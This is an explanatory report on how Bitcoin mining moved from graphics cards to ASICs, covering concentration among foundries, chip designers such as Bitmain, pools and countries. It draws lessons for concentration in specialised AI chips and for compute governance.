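# Bitcoin mining's move from GPUs to ASICs, and what it suggests about specialised AI hardware

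## How Bitcoin mining works and how concentration is measured

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 with no central bank or company in charge. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of one shared record of payments, the blockchain. Miners compete to add the next batch of payments to it by repeating one computation, and they earn new bitcoins when they win. They first ran this computation on the ordinary processors of personal computers, began switching to graphics cards in October 2010, and began buying chips that can do only this computation in early 2013.

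AI companies have begun a similar move, from graphics processors towards chips designed for neural networks. Miners made the change earlier and took it much further, so their history helps show whether control over a computation becomes more or less concentrated when it moves from general chips to specialised ones. The answer depends partly on how miners earn money and partly on whose control we measure.

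### Proof of work

A miner gathers pending payments into a *block*. The block starts with a short header, which contains a digest of the payments, a timestamp, a link to the previous block and a number the miner can choose freely, called the *nonce*. The miner feeds the header into a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin uses a hash function called SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. If one character of the input changes, the whole output changes, and nobody knows a way to work back from a desired output to an input.

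The other computers on the network accept a block only if its hash falls below a threshold called the *target*. Miners cannot control the hash, so they keep changing the nonce and hashing again until the result is low enough. A low hash is therefore evidence that someone has made a great many guesses, which is why the method is called proof of work. Anyone can check the hash with one computation.

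Taylor (2017), a computer engineer who traced the history of mining hardware, gives the target as roughly 2^224 divided by a number called the difficulty. There are 2^256 possible hashes, so a valid block takes on average 2^32 × difficulty guesses. In July 2017 the difficulty was about 850 billion, so a block took about 3.7 × 10^21 guesses. At one block every ten minutes, that is about 6 exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. By the end of 2024 the network's hash rate had reached 796 EH/s, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

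Blocks did not arrive any faster for it. Every 2,016 blocks, which ought to take two weeks, the Bitcoin software resets the difficulty by a rule that the University of New Mexico's *Bitcoin Mining*, a set of lecture slides, writes as follows:

*new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time taken by the last 2,016 blocks)*

If miners double their hash rate at the start of a 2,016-block period, blocks come every five minutes and the period takes one week instead of two. The difficulty then doubles, which restores the ten-minute pace. When miners leave, the same rule lowers the difficulty.

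### A fixed prize, shared by hash rate

Whoever finds a valid block collects new bitcoins, plus any fees that payers attached. The number of new coins started at 50 per block and halves about every four years; since April 2024 it has been 3.125. At 144 blocks a day, miners worldwide collect a total of 450 new bitcoins a day. The dollar value of these coins and fees depends on the price of bitcoin, and fees also vary with demand for payments. Extra computing power doesn't increase the total coins or fees, except briefly, until the difficulty adjusts.

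Every guess has the same chance of success, so a miner's expected share of the prize equals the miner's share of all guesses:

*expected daily reward = total daily reward × own hash rate ÷ network hash rate*

The University of New Mexico slides include the example of an Antminer S9, a popular mining machine of the time. It made 14 trillion guesses a second (14 TH/s), which was 4.4 millionths of the network's 3.2 million TH/s. Its owner could expect to find a block once every 4.3 years, with a 79% chance of finding none in a given year. Few people can wait that long for income, so most miners join a pool, a service that combines their hash rate and shares out the rewards.

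Because the total reward is fixed and miners share it in proportion to their computing power, a miner who buys a second machine earns more only because everyone else earns slightly less. If all miners double their machines, they earn the same number of bitcoins as before but pay twice as much for electricity. Each machine therefore earns less as miners add computing power. Taylor reports that difficulty grew by an average of 13.7% every two weeks from 2009 to 2017. At that rate, a machine makes 56.7% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a customer who receives a new model three months late has lost more than half of what the machine could have earned.

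Hash rate also gives miners power over the record. Two miners sometimes extend the blockchain in different directions, and the network then follows the longest chain, as Nakamoto proposed in *Bitcoin*, the pseudonymous white paper behind the system. Anyone with more than half of the hash rate can extend a chain faster than all other miners combined, and so decide which chain the network follows. They could keep chosen payments out of the record, or pay for something, take delivery, and then build a longer chain that omits the payment. They could not award themselves extra coins, because the other computers would reject the block.

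The University of New Mexico slides describe a strategy that could give a miner an advantage with less than half of the hash rate. The miner keeps new blocks secret for a while so that rivals waste their effort. If the miner wins half of the resulting races, the strategy is profitable from 25% of the hash rate upwards. At the time of the slides, nobody had seen it used in practice.

Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that controlling a majority of Bitcoin's hash rate would take 1.74 million machines of a recent model, at about $11 billion, plus $7.3 million a day for electricity. It warns that the true cost would be much higher. One reason is that this many machines would match only about half of the hash rate already running. The existing miners would presumably carry on, so an outsider would need roughly twice as many. A pool operator is in a different position because it directs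 machines that other people have paid for.

### Four kinds of chip

Miners have used four kinds of chip, each less flexible than the one before but cheaper to run per guess. The usual measure of efficiency is joules per terahash (J/TH), where a terahash is 10^12 guesses and a lower figure is better.

A CPU (central processing unit), the main chip of a personal computer, can run any program. Much of its circuitry exists to handle irregular work, but hashing is highly regular, so most of that circuitry does nothing useful. Only a rough figure is available for the CPU's energy use. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* reports an estimate that a specialised mining chip of its day used a millionth of the energy of a 2009 CPU. If that chip resembled the one in the Antminer S9, which used about 100 J/TH, the CPU used roughly 100 million J/TH.

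A GPU (graphics processing unit) can run many similar operations at once but is slower on irregular tasks. It suits mining because guesses do not depend on one another. The AMD 7970, a $450 card, made 675 million guesses a second. Taylor puts its power draw at about 200 watts, which works out to roughly 300,000 J/TH.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after it is made. A miner could configure one as a row of hashing circuits and later reuse it for something else, but few hobbyists had the skills to do this. A board with four FPGAs made 860 million guesses a second. Taylor gives its power draw as 39 watts in one place and about 60 in another, which works out to roughly 45,000 to 70,000 J/TH.

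An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip permanently built for one task. A Bitcoin mining ASIC computes SHA-256 hashes, and when it can no longer mine at a profit, its owner can sell it to someone with cheaper power or scrap it. One of the first, from 2013, needed about 7,600 J/TH. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) rates it as 40 times more efficient than the AMD card, even though the card was made with a much newer process (28 nanometres against 130), so 40 is a low estimate of the gain from specialisation alone. Later ASICs combined better designs with newer processes, and by June 2024 the average machine in use needed 28.2 J/TH, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

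Because the prize is fixed, an efficiency gap of this size leaves no profitable use for the less efficient machine. By Taylor's figures for July 2017, 1,800 new bitcoins a day at $2,500 each were divided among 6 EH/s, so each TH/s earned about 75 cents a day. At his electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an Antminer S9 used about 47 cents of electricity a day to produce each TH/s. AMD cards would have used around $1,400 of electricity a day to produce the same amount.

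Xie and colleagues write that the efficiency of specialised hardware and the cost of designing and deploying it both rise exponentially with the degree of specialisation. The one-time part of that cost is called non-recurring engineering cost (NRE). It covers the design of the chip and the masks used to print it, and the designer pays it before selling any chips. NRE is the most obvious way specialised chips might concentrate an industry, since few firms can afford it and those that can will want to spread it over many chips. It is less clear how far this explains what happened in mining.

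### Five layers of control

"Control over mining" could mean several things. In *SoK*, a survey of research on decentralisation, Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) divide a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware to geography. For each layer, they ask who holds the relevant resource and what those holders could break with it. Defenders and critics of Bitcoin can disagree about whether it is decentralised because they are often looking at different layers.

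A comparison with AI can do without some of their layers, such as wallets and token ownership, and needs one that they do not treat separately, the factory that makes the chips. That leaves five:

- The foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung, manufactures chips that others have designed, and can refuse or delay an order.
- The chip designer decides who receives the newest machines first. A defect or a hidden backdoor in its product would reach all its customers.
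- The machine owner decides whether a machine runs, and for whom.
- The pool usually chooses which payments go into a block. In AI, a cloud company or a laboratory occupies the comparable position, since it decides what the machines compute.
- The country can tax, restrict or ban whatever stands on its territory.

Concentration can differ greatly between layers of the same network. In a hypothetical network, twenty owners each hold 5% of the hash rate, and four of them live in each of five countries. They bought their machines from two designers, one of which supplied 80%, and both designers use the same foundry. The owners have joined four pools, which have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the hash rate.

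| Layer | Shares of hash rate | HHI | Fewest parties with over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chip designer | 80%, 20% | 6,800 | 1 |
| Machine owner | twenty at 5% | 500 | 11 |
| Pool | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3,000 | 2 |
| Country | five at 20% | 2,000 | 3 |

The third column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of concentration in competition policy. It is the sum of the squares of each party's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

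The last column counts the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half. This matters in Bitcoin because parties with a majority of the hash rate can rewrite the record. But the count leaves out much of how the shares are distributed. A network split 51 to 49 between two parties scores 1, as does a network with one party at 51% and forty-nine at 1% each, although their HHIs are 5,002 and 2,650. The HHI reflects every share but doesn't show whether any party has crossed an important threshold, such as 50%.

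Among the 46 mining firms that answered Cambridge Judge Business School's question about hardware in 2024, one manufacturer had made the machines behind 82% of the hash rate, another 15% and a third 2.1%, for an HHI of about 6,950. Mining pools were less concentrated, with an HHI of about 1,990 in the second half of that year, though the two largest together directed 55% of the network's hash rate. The hardware sample includes many American firms, so differences of a few hundred points in its HHI mean little.

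Machine ownership is much harder to measure. Ovezik and colleagues call it highly diverse, but they found no concrete data and relied on "folklore evidence". The Cambridge survey gives some reason to doubt their claim, since its 49 respondents accounted for nearly 48% of the hash rate.

Neither measure captures how firmly a party holds its share. A machine's owner can move it to another pool almost at once, so a pool with a 40% share keeps that share only while its members stay. The owner cannot change who designed the machine's chip after buying it. Both measures are also inaccurate when one company operates under several names or at several layers.

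### Why the number of operators matters to a regulator

Frontier compute is the computing power companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centres and cloud services it needs, for instance by controlling chip exports or requiring large data centres to report what they run.

How well such a policy works depends heavily on how many operators it has to cover. A regulator can send inspectors to each of five operators, and will probably notice if one stops cooperating. Inspecting five thousand is expensive, and a determined developer can move its work to whichever operator checks its customers least. However, when there are only a few operators, each has more power over the regulator and everyone else.

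Half of all computing power is a special threshold in Bitcoin but not in AI, so for AI the number of parties that together hold a majority is only a convenient summary of concentration. The layer being measured, such as chipmaking or chip operation, matters at least as much as that number because it determines what a rule can do. A foundry can refuse to make next year's chips, but it can't control the chips already running, so a government that wants to stop those has to deal with their operators.

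## The first mining ASICs, 2012–2014

Mining records only partly support the idea that ASICs broke up a system in which mining was widely dispersed. Many Bitcoin users remember the years before ASICs as a time when anyone with a home computer could mine on roughly equal terms. *Why ASICs may be good for Bitcoin*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), reports that many of them regretted the loss of Nakamoto's "one computer, one vote".

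### Who mined on graphics cards

The blockchain shows which address received the reward for each block, but not who owned the address, and a miner could use a new one for every block. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) inferred which addresses had the same owner between January 2009 and February 2011. One of their main clues was a counter that early mining software wrote into each block. It started at zero whenever a miner started the program and rose steadily while the program ran, so the blocks from one session form a line on a graph of counter against time. Miners also tended to combine many rewards later in a single payment to one address. If at least three of the rewards in such a payment came from blocks on the same line, the researchers assumed that all the addresses in it had one owner.

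The method was tested on forum posts in which people had identified their own addresses. It joined 2,978 of 2,982 pairs with the same owner and kept apart 13,221 of 13,308 pairs with different owners. The test is a little easier than it looks, because many of the same-owner pairs come from a few people who posted long lists of addresses.

Sixty-four miners produced most of the coins of those two years. Nakamoto mined about 41% of the 64 miners' coins and stopped in May 2010, so the total is better evidence about CPU mining than about GPU mining. The best evidence on GPUs comes from one week around the start of October 2010. One of the first people to mine with graphics cards, whom the researchers call Agent #2, appears to have had a majority of the hash rate during five separate six-hour periods that week.

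Blackburn and colleagues infer each miner's hash rate from the number of blocks it found, so a lucky run could make a miner's share look larger than it was. Six hours is about 36 blocks, and a miner with 30% of the hash rate would find more than half of them less than once in 250 such periods. A miner with 45% would do so about one time in five. Agent #2 may therefore have fallen short of a majority, but not by much.

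Their evidence from shorter periods is weaker. They found 28 miners besides Nakamoto who mined most of a run of six or more blocks, and they treat each run as an opportunity to attack. But someone with a steady quarter of the hash rate would find six blocks in a row about 20 times in two years by luck alone, and they observed 21 such runs. They also calculate that runs were about as common as they would be in a network of five equal miners, where nobody has a majority, though any three could combine to get one.

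They found no sign that anyone used a majority to attack. Agent #2's lead did not last. Thousands of small miners joined in the second half of 2010 and early 2011, and mining income became much less unequal. Ordinary shops sold the graphics cards and the software was free, so other miners could copy the early GPU miners within months. The data end in February 2011 and don't cover most of the GPU period.

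Large miners had some advantages even with shop-bought hardware. Taylor describes a standard rig of five cards hung over one cheap motherboard, which spread the cost of the other parts across the cards. One enthusiast ran 69 cards on a rack cooled by 12 box fans. At 300 watts a card, that is about 21 kilowatts, far more than a normal home can supply, and most successful miners moved to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity.

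### Chips paid for by hobbyists

FPGA boards, which reached miners in June 2011, used much less electricity than graphics cards but cost more for the same hash rate. Their most successful seller was Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas. In June 2012 it began taking orders for machines based on an ASIC that it had not yet produced. The three models ranged from a $149 box, rated at 4.5 billion guesses a second (4.5 GH/s), to a $30,000 machine rated at 1,500 GH/s. Taylor calculates that, at those prices, a dollar spent on the new machines would earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins as a dollar spent on GPUs.

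Three Chinese founders set up ASICMiner a few weeks later, largely to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only source of mining ASICs and gaining control of the blockchain. They planned to keep their machines and use them to mine on behalf of shareholders. After answering hundreds of questions on Bitcoin forums, they sold shares through GLBSE, an online exchange that traded in bitcoins. A second Chinese team, Avalon, sold 300 machines in advance. Its customers had little to judge it by except that one founder, N.G. Zhang, had designed a leading FPGA board.

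| Team | Process | Reported cost of the chip | Money from the public | First machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Labs | 65 nm | about $500,000 | over $250,000 of orders on the first day | promised for November 2012, then repeatedly delayed |
| Avalon | 110 nm | $200,000–300,000 | 300 machines at $1,299, about $390,000 | 30 January 2013 |
| ASICMiner | 130 nm | about $150,000 | 163,962 shares, about $160,000 | by 14 February 2013 |

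Chip makers name a manufacturing process by a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number generally means a newer process, which makes more efficient chips but needs more expensive masks. The two Chinese teams could afford only old processes, and each raised a little more than its process cost. Butterfly Labs also had venture capital. In *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, mrb guessed that the investors had put in at least $1 million, and reported a community estimate of $2–4 million in orders by late 2012.

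The chip costs in the table come from makers' statements collected in *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think* (mrb, 2013), and they include a small first batch of chips. A reader with experience of chip projects objected that he had never seen a team finish a design for less than $500,000. mrb replied that a mining chip is exceptionally simple because it repeats one small circuit many times, and that it needs little special testing because a chip that finds solutions at the expected rate must be working.

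*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an academic model of chip design costs, estimates the cost of the masks alone at $290,000 for 130 nm and $700,000 for 65 nm, well above the makers' totals. But it assumes nine layers of wiring, and a chip with fewer layers needs fewer masks.

All of these sums are tiny by the standards of the chip industry. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users organised and financed machines that mined far better than anything from Intel, Nvidia or AMD. In a passage quoted on Bitcoin Wiki, Taylor contrasts their budgets with reports of $100 million or more for other chip projects of the time. A large company had little reason to compete with them. In January 2013, miners worldwide earned 3,600 new bitcoins a day at about $19 each, or some $25 million a year, and nobody could be sure that Bitcoin would last.

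Avalon delivered first. Jeff Garzik, a Bitcoin developer, received one of its machines on 30 January 2013. It ran at 66 GH/s and was earning about 11 bitcoins a day, or $210, according to mrb in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*. At that rate it would earn back its price of 108 bitcoins in ten days. Another project, bASIC, had taken orders but fell behind, lost customers to its rivals and shut down still owing refunds.

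ASICMiner had 2 TH/s running by 14 February and aimed to install 800 boards that month, each with 64 chips, which together would have produced about 17 TH/s. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware* estimated that some 300 Avalon machines would exceed the hash rate of the whole network, which implies that the network then had about 20 TH/s. ASICMiner, which was founded to prevent one firm from dominating mining, was therefore planning to install nearly as much hash rate as everyone else combined. By October 2013 its shares had risen to 40 times their original price.

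### When a chip pays for its design

Suppose that designing an ASIC costs *F* dollars before it does any work. Each unit of work then costs *a* dollars on the ASIC, compared with *g* dollars on GPUs. A job of *Q* units costs *gQ* on GPUs and *F + aQ* on the ASIC. The ASIC is cheaper when *F + aQ* is less than *gQ*, which means

*Q > F ÷ (g − a)*

For mining, a convenient unit is one GH/s of capacity. The AMD 7970, at $450 for 0.675 GH/s, gives a *g* of about $667. Butterfly Labs' middle model, at $1,299 for 60 GH/s, gives an *a* of about $22. This is a selling price and not a production cost, so it probably makes the ASIC look slightly worse than it was. With the reported $500,000 for a 65 nm chip,

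*Q > 500,000 ÷ (667 − 22) ≈ 775 GH/s*

That is 13 of the company's machines, or about 1,150 graphics cards. It was only about 4% of the network's hash rate in January 2013, so a group of hobbyists could reach it. Including half a year of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour lowers the break-even to about 560 GH/s, because GPUs use much more power than ASICs. Doubling the ASIC's cost per GH/s would have raised the break-even only to about 800 GH/s. Once the new chip is much cheaper to use than the old one, the break-even depends almost entirely on *F* and *g*.

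Khazraee and colleagues use a rougher test for any specialised chip, including those for video or neural networks. The chip will at least break even if the existing computation costs more than twice as much as designing the chip, and the chip at least halves the cost per unit of work. Half of the old budget then covers the work, and the other half more than covers the design. In this example, the test requires $1 million of spending on GPUs, or 1,500 GH/s. The test is stricter than the formula because it assumes only a twofold saving, whereas the mining ASIC cut the hardware price per GH/s about thirtyfold.

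A miner keeps the saving from a specialised chip only until other miners have similar chips, whereas a company that builds a chip to process its own videos keeps the saving for as long as it has videos to process. The miner's saving is temporary because all miners share a fixed reward.

### What a late machine was worth

According to the Ethereum Foundation (2014), the network had reached about 100,000 TH/s by June 2014. That was 5,000 times its level at the end of January 2013. Avalon contributed to this growth by selling bare chips as well as machines, which let others design their own hardware around the chips. Taylor reports that Avalon sold more than 100 batches of 10,000 chips, enough for around 220 TH/s. By June 2014 a graphics card would have earned far less than its electricity cost, even at the record bitcoin price of the previous November.

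A 5,000-fold rise spread evenly over the period is about 27% every two weeks, twice the long-run average. An Avalon machine that cost 108 bitcoins, started on 30 January 2013 and earned 11 bitcoins a day would make 154 in its first two weeks. If difficulty then rose by 27% every two weeks, the machine would make about 730 in its lifetime. It would make about 160 if it arrived three months late and only 34 if it arrived six months late, before electricity. Difficulty actually rose unevenly, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a delay could turn a large profit into a loss.

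A rising bitcoin price could make such a loss look like a profit. The machine cost $1,299, and the 34 bitcoins it earned were worth about $42,000 at the November 2013 peak of $1,242 each. But the 108 bitcoins spent on the machine would have been worth about $134,000 if the buyer had kept them. Taylor therefore measures both a machine's cost and its earnings in bitcoins.

Princeton CITP's post on the new hardware asked why a maker would sell an early machine rather than keep it, if it was so profitable, and gave three possible reasons. Buyers might have cheaper electricity. Avalon's founders were said to have had no other way to raise the money. Butterfly Labs claimed it wanted to spread machines widely so that nobody could take over the network. The post described none of these reasons as fully convincing.

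The need for money seems enough to explain why makers sold the first machines instead of mining with them. They sold the machines before they had any chips, so customers in effect lent them the cost of the design and took on the risk that the machines would arrive late or that the price of bitcoin would fall.

Even a maker with working chips might prefer to sell machines rather than mine with them, if buyers would pay most of what they expected to earn. Avalon charged 75 bitcoins for a machine in both February and March 2013. The dollar price rose with the exchange rate from $1,600 to $5,500, and both batches sold out almost immediately. Makers also needed somewhere to put the machines they kept. ASICMiner struggled to expand its data centre and began selling boards from it, then USB sticks with one chip each.

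As ASIC makers became richer, more of them mined for themselves. Taylor gives three reasons. A company that owns both its chips and its data centre can design them to suit each other, without allowing for customers' different voltages and climates. It can start mining sooner, because it doesn't have to package, ship and support each machine. And it doesn't have to delay a chip while engineers adjust it to match an advertised specification.

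Large customers could also get machines before small ones by negotiating for the first units of each new model. One large data-centre operator paid the design costs of BitFury, another chip maker, in return for its first 40,000 chips. At BitFury's rated speed, these chips together ran at 100 TH/s, five times the speed of the whole network at the start of the year. Hobbyists who ordered a single machine usually had no such bargaining power, and their machine arrived after most of its potential earnings were gone.

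### Many entrants, few survivors

Butterfly Labs had promised the most advanced of the first three chips, and its customers waited longest. The chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine that used it. The smallest model needed two chips instead of the planned one. Butterfly Labs had advertised about 1,000 J/TH but delivered about 6,000, and it took nearly a year to clear its backlog.

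Butterfly Labs then took orders for a new model, the Monarch, at $2,499 to $4,680. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had delivered few if any by August 2014. In September a federal court froze the company's assets and appointed a receiver to run it, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that more than 20,000 customers had still not received the machines they had paid for, and that Butterfly Labs had allegedly mined with customers' machines before delivering them. A company that had been paid in advance could gain by delaying delivery to mine with the machines, since they earned the most in their first weeks.

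Butterfly Labs later agreed to a settlement that set a judgment of $38.6 million but suspended part of it because, according to the FTC, the defendants could not pay. The company told Bitcoin Magazine that the case had no merit and that it had settled for $15,000 to avoid further legal costs. The settlement also barred it from taking payment in advance, as it had done to finance its first chip, unless it could deliver within 30 days.

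Other newcomers had more experience and more money, but they faced stronger competition. Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017. BitFury's 55 nm chip appeared in mid-2013 and used about 800 J/TH. KnCMiner of Sweden reached 28 nm that October, and two American start-ups, HashFast and CoinTerra, followed soon after. CoinTerra took only eight months to design its chip and ship a machine, according to Merritt's *Bitcoin ASIC in Chips-to-$ Race* (2014).

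HashFast's and CoinTerra's chips were made on a newer process than BitFury's and cost less per unit of hash rate, but they used more than 1,100 J/TH and needed water cooling. BitFury had used its lead of several months to install huge numbers of its more efficient chips, and other makers were bringing out 28 nm machines at the same time. Taylor says this limited the usefulness of HashFast's and CoinTerra's machines and contributed to both companies' failure. CoinTerra filed for bankruptcy in January 2015.

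Design costs had risen too. Khazraee and colleagues put the cost of masks for a 28 nm chip at $2.25 million, and a new chip now had to compete with other ASICs instead of GPUs. If it saved a buyer $1 per GH/s compared with a rival's machine, it would break even at about 2,250 TH/s, nearly 3,000 times the break-even for the 65 nm chip. But the network had grown even faster, so 2,250 TH/s was only about 2% of its hash rate in June 2014, a smaller share than the first chip had needed. The market therefore had room for several designers at these costs.

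A designer also had to sell that much before a better chip appeared, which left perhaps a few months. An error in the power estimate or a delay at the foundry could use up most of that time, and customers who had paid in advance would then want their money back. By 2017, Taylor listed only two main publicly known contenders, BitFury and Bitmain, which had entered the market in 2013. Both had moved to a 16 nm process, for which Khazraee and colleagues estimated that the masks alone cost $5.7 million.

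## Bitmain and the market for mining chips

Micree Zhan and Wu Jihan founded Bitmain in Beijing in 2013. IEEE Spectrum lists BitFury, KnCMiner, Butterfly Labs, Canaan (which makes the Avalon machines) and about 20 other companies as Bitmain's rivals that year. By 2017 Bitmain was selling roughly three-quarters of the world's mining hardware. It nearly ran out of cash in 2018 and lost much of its market share to a company run by its former chip designer, then recovered.

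### Bitmain's share from 2017 to 2026

In September 2018 Bitmain applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its draft prospectus claimed 74.5% of the world market for mining hardware, according to Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018). The figure came from research that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan did for Bitmain. Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* explains that the figure is a share of 2017 sales revenue, and it covers machines for all coins.

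Bitmain claimed even more in documents it had shown to private investors: 85% of the market for all coins, and 77% for Bitcoin alone. BitMEX Research analysed the leaked documents in *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO* (2018). A company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer flattering numbers, but the investment firm Bernstein put Bitmain's share of Bitcoin hardware at 70–80% (Fortune, 2018), so three-quarters is probably about right.

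In *Battle For ASIC Supremacy* (2020), BitMEX Research measured market share by hash rate sold instead of revenue, as a chart reproduced by ForkLog shows. Bitmain's share fell from 75% in 2017 to 46% in 2019, while that of MicroBT, another Chinese maker, rose from 7% to 35%. BeInCrypto's *Powerful Bitcoin Mining Hardware* and Cryptonewz's *Competition Between Bitcoin Mining ASIC Manufacturers Is Heating Up* both reported the findings. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from more than 5,600 to about 3,500 over the same period.

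| Date | Bitmain | MicroBT | Canaan | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74.5% | – | – | sales revenue, all coins | Bitmain's prospectus |
| 2017 | 75% | 7% | – | hash rate sold | BitMEX Research |
| 2019 | 46% | 35% | 12% | hash rate sold | BitMEX Research |
| June 2024 | 82.0% | 15.0% | 2.1% | hash rate of 46 surveyed firms | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| Early 2026 | about 80% | – | – | global market | Bloomingbit |

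The jump from 46% to 82% partly reflects a change in what was measured. Cambridge Judge Business School counted the machines miners owned, including those bought years earlier. Respondents ran 75.4% of their hash rate in the United States, and the survey collected no data from China. MicroBT may have sold more in places the survey barely reached.

The respondents ran nearly half of the network, so if Bitmain had made only 50% of everyone else's machines, its share of the whole network would have been roughly 65%. Its share would have fallen below half only if it had made less than about 21% of the machines outside the survey. Bitmain was therefore very likely the majority supplier in 2024, but the 82% figure may be too high.

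In early 2026 the crypto-news site Bloomingbit put Bitmain's share of the global market at roughly 80%. This is the newest figure, but it adds little because it is so close to Cambridge's that it may just repeat it. *Chinese Dominance in Bitcoin Mining Poses a National Security Threat* (2025), a paper that argues for US action, says Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan together make more than 95% of Bitcoin mining machines.

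### How Bitmain got ahead

The rising cost of chip design explains little of Bitmain's lead. Bitmain sold 1.07 million Antminer S9s in 2017 alone, so the estimated $5.7 million for the masks for its 16 nm chip came to about $5 per machine. A rival that sold 200,000 machines would have paid about $28 per machine. The difference is less than 2% of the S9's average price of $1,257. Even if engineers' salaries and software tripled the cost, the rival's disadvantage would be under 6% of that price.

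Bitmain paid a much larger sum to its foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, before receiving any chips. These prepayments stood at $43 million at the end of 2016 and $866 million a year later. The second figure is about 150 times the estimated cost of the masks, and 80% of what Bitmain spent making the products it sold in 2017. Making mining chips is risky for a foundry because it can't sell them to anyone outside mining if the customer fails. BitMEX Research adds that TSMC considered Bitmain's plans too optimistic, which may be why it asked for so much in advance.

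Bitdeer, a newer maker of mining machines, has to ask TSMC for an allocation of chips, and TSMC decides according to its own priorities, so money alone doesn't secure capacity. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* quotes an executive who says a company can't simply order 100 EH/s of chips for the next three months. Bitdeer's production cycle takes six to seven months. Mining firms also compete with customers such as Apple for the newest manufacturing processes.

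This delay gives a big advantage to whichever maker has booked the most capacity when the price of bitcoin rises:

1. Mining becomes more profitable at once, but makers can sell only the machines whose chips they ordered months earlier.
2. The maker with the most chips sells the most machines, at high prices. Bitmain's gross margin on the S9 (the share of the price left after production costs) was 56% in 2017 and 70% in early 2018.
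3. Customers pay in advance, which helps finance the next order. Bitdeer takes deposits of 25% to 50%.
4. Profits and outside investment pay for the rest. Bitmain made $1.25 billion in 2017 and raised another $785 million from investors between August 2017 and August 2018.
5. The maker can then book more capacity than its rivals for the next round.

Bitmain sold about 1.9 million S9 mining machines in the 27 months to March 2018. BitMEX Research estimated that no rival could deliver more than a few hundred thousand machines a year.

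Fast design helped much less in this period. Bitmain's S9 came out in December 2015 and used about 110 J/TH. Bitmain then tried at least three times to replace the S9's chip, on 16, 12 and 10 nm processes, and failed each time. By August 2018 Innosilicon had a machine that used 80 J/TH, and MicroBT had one that used 65 J/TH.

Buyers had reasons to choose the S9 anyway. It was reliable and ran at a steady hash rate, while the more efficient Dragonmint T1's hash rate varied more than its buyers expected. Efficiency also matters less when mining pays well. In July 2017, mining earned 75 cents a day per TH/s. With electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using 110 J/TH instead of 65 would have added only about 5 cents a day per TH/s to the power bill. BitMEX also noted, in tests covered by The Block's *Bitmain still has 'slight edge' over rival MicroBT, says BitMEX* (2020), that a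 farm saves on maintenance by staying with the brand it already owns.

### The bust of 2018

Bitmain expected strong growth and ordered heavily in early 2018. When the price of bitcoin fell, it had to cut prices to sell its stock. The S9 sold for an average of $1,719 in the first quarter but $499 in August, when BitMEX estimated its production cost at $557.

BitMEX first suspected that Bitmain was selling below cost to drive weaker rivals out, though it also pointed to the unsold stock. Bitmain's prospectus gives more support to the second explanation. The company wrote down its inventory by $391 million in the first half of 2018 and admitted that slow sales had left it with too many machines. Both explanations could be true, since selling at a loss hurts competitors whatever its purpose, but the excess stock gave Bitmain a good reason to cut prices even without rivals.

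In *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* (2018), BitMEX Research calculated that Bitmain lost $395 million in the second quarter of 2018. It also found $493 million of write-downs on foundry prepayments and inventory in the 18 months to June, which it attributed mainly to failed chips. That total may also include working machines that Bitmain could not sell, so the cost of the failed designs alone is unclear. The write-downs were many times the cost of any set of masks.

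Bitmain had only $105 million of cash in March 2018, partly because it had spent most of the previous year's operating cash flow on Bitcoin Cash, a rival currency whose price then fell. New investors saved the company, but they could not sell their shares in Hong Kong because the listing application lapsed in March 2019. The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019) reports that Bitmain pleaded with regulators to be "more inclusive to this young industry".

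Busts can therefore also hurt the largest maker, because a maker with huge orders loses more when demand collapses. Bitmain's share of hash rate sold fell by 29 percentage points between 2017 and 2019. It survived mainly because investors had put in $735 million in the summer of 2018, apparently expecting the boom to return. HashFast and CoinTerra had not found similar funding four years earlier.

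### One producer for every miner

Some economists have argued that mining hardware will end up with a single supplier even without booms or foundry queues. In the model from a later version of Arnosti and Weinberg's work on Bitcoin as a natural oligopoly, every miner can also make machines, and one of them ends up supplying all the others. Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa reached a similar result in *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance*. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) summarise both models in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*.

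Suppose company A can make a mining machine for $500 and company B can make an identical one for $600. Miners buy whichever is cheaper. A charges $599 and sells to everyone, because B would lose money at that price.

Even if A also wants to mine, it does better to sell to competing miners than to refuse them. If A refused, they would buy from B for $600. Their machines would reduce A's mining income just as much, and A would miss the profit on the sale.

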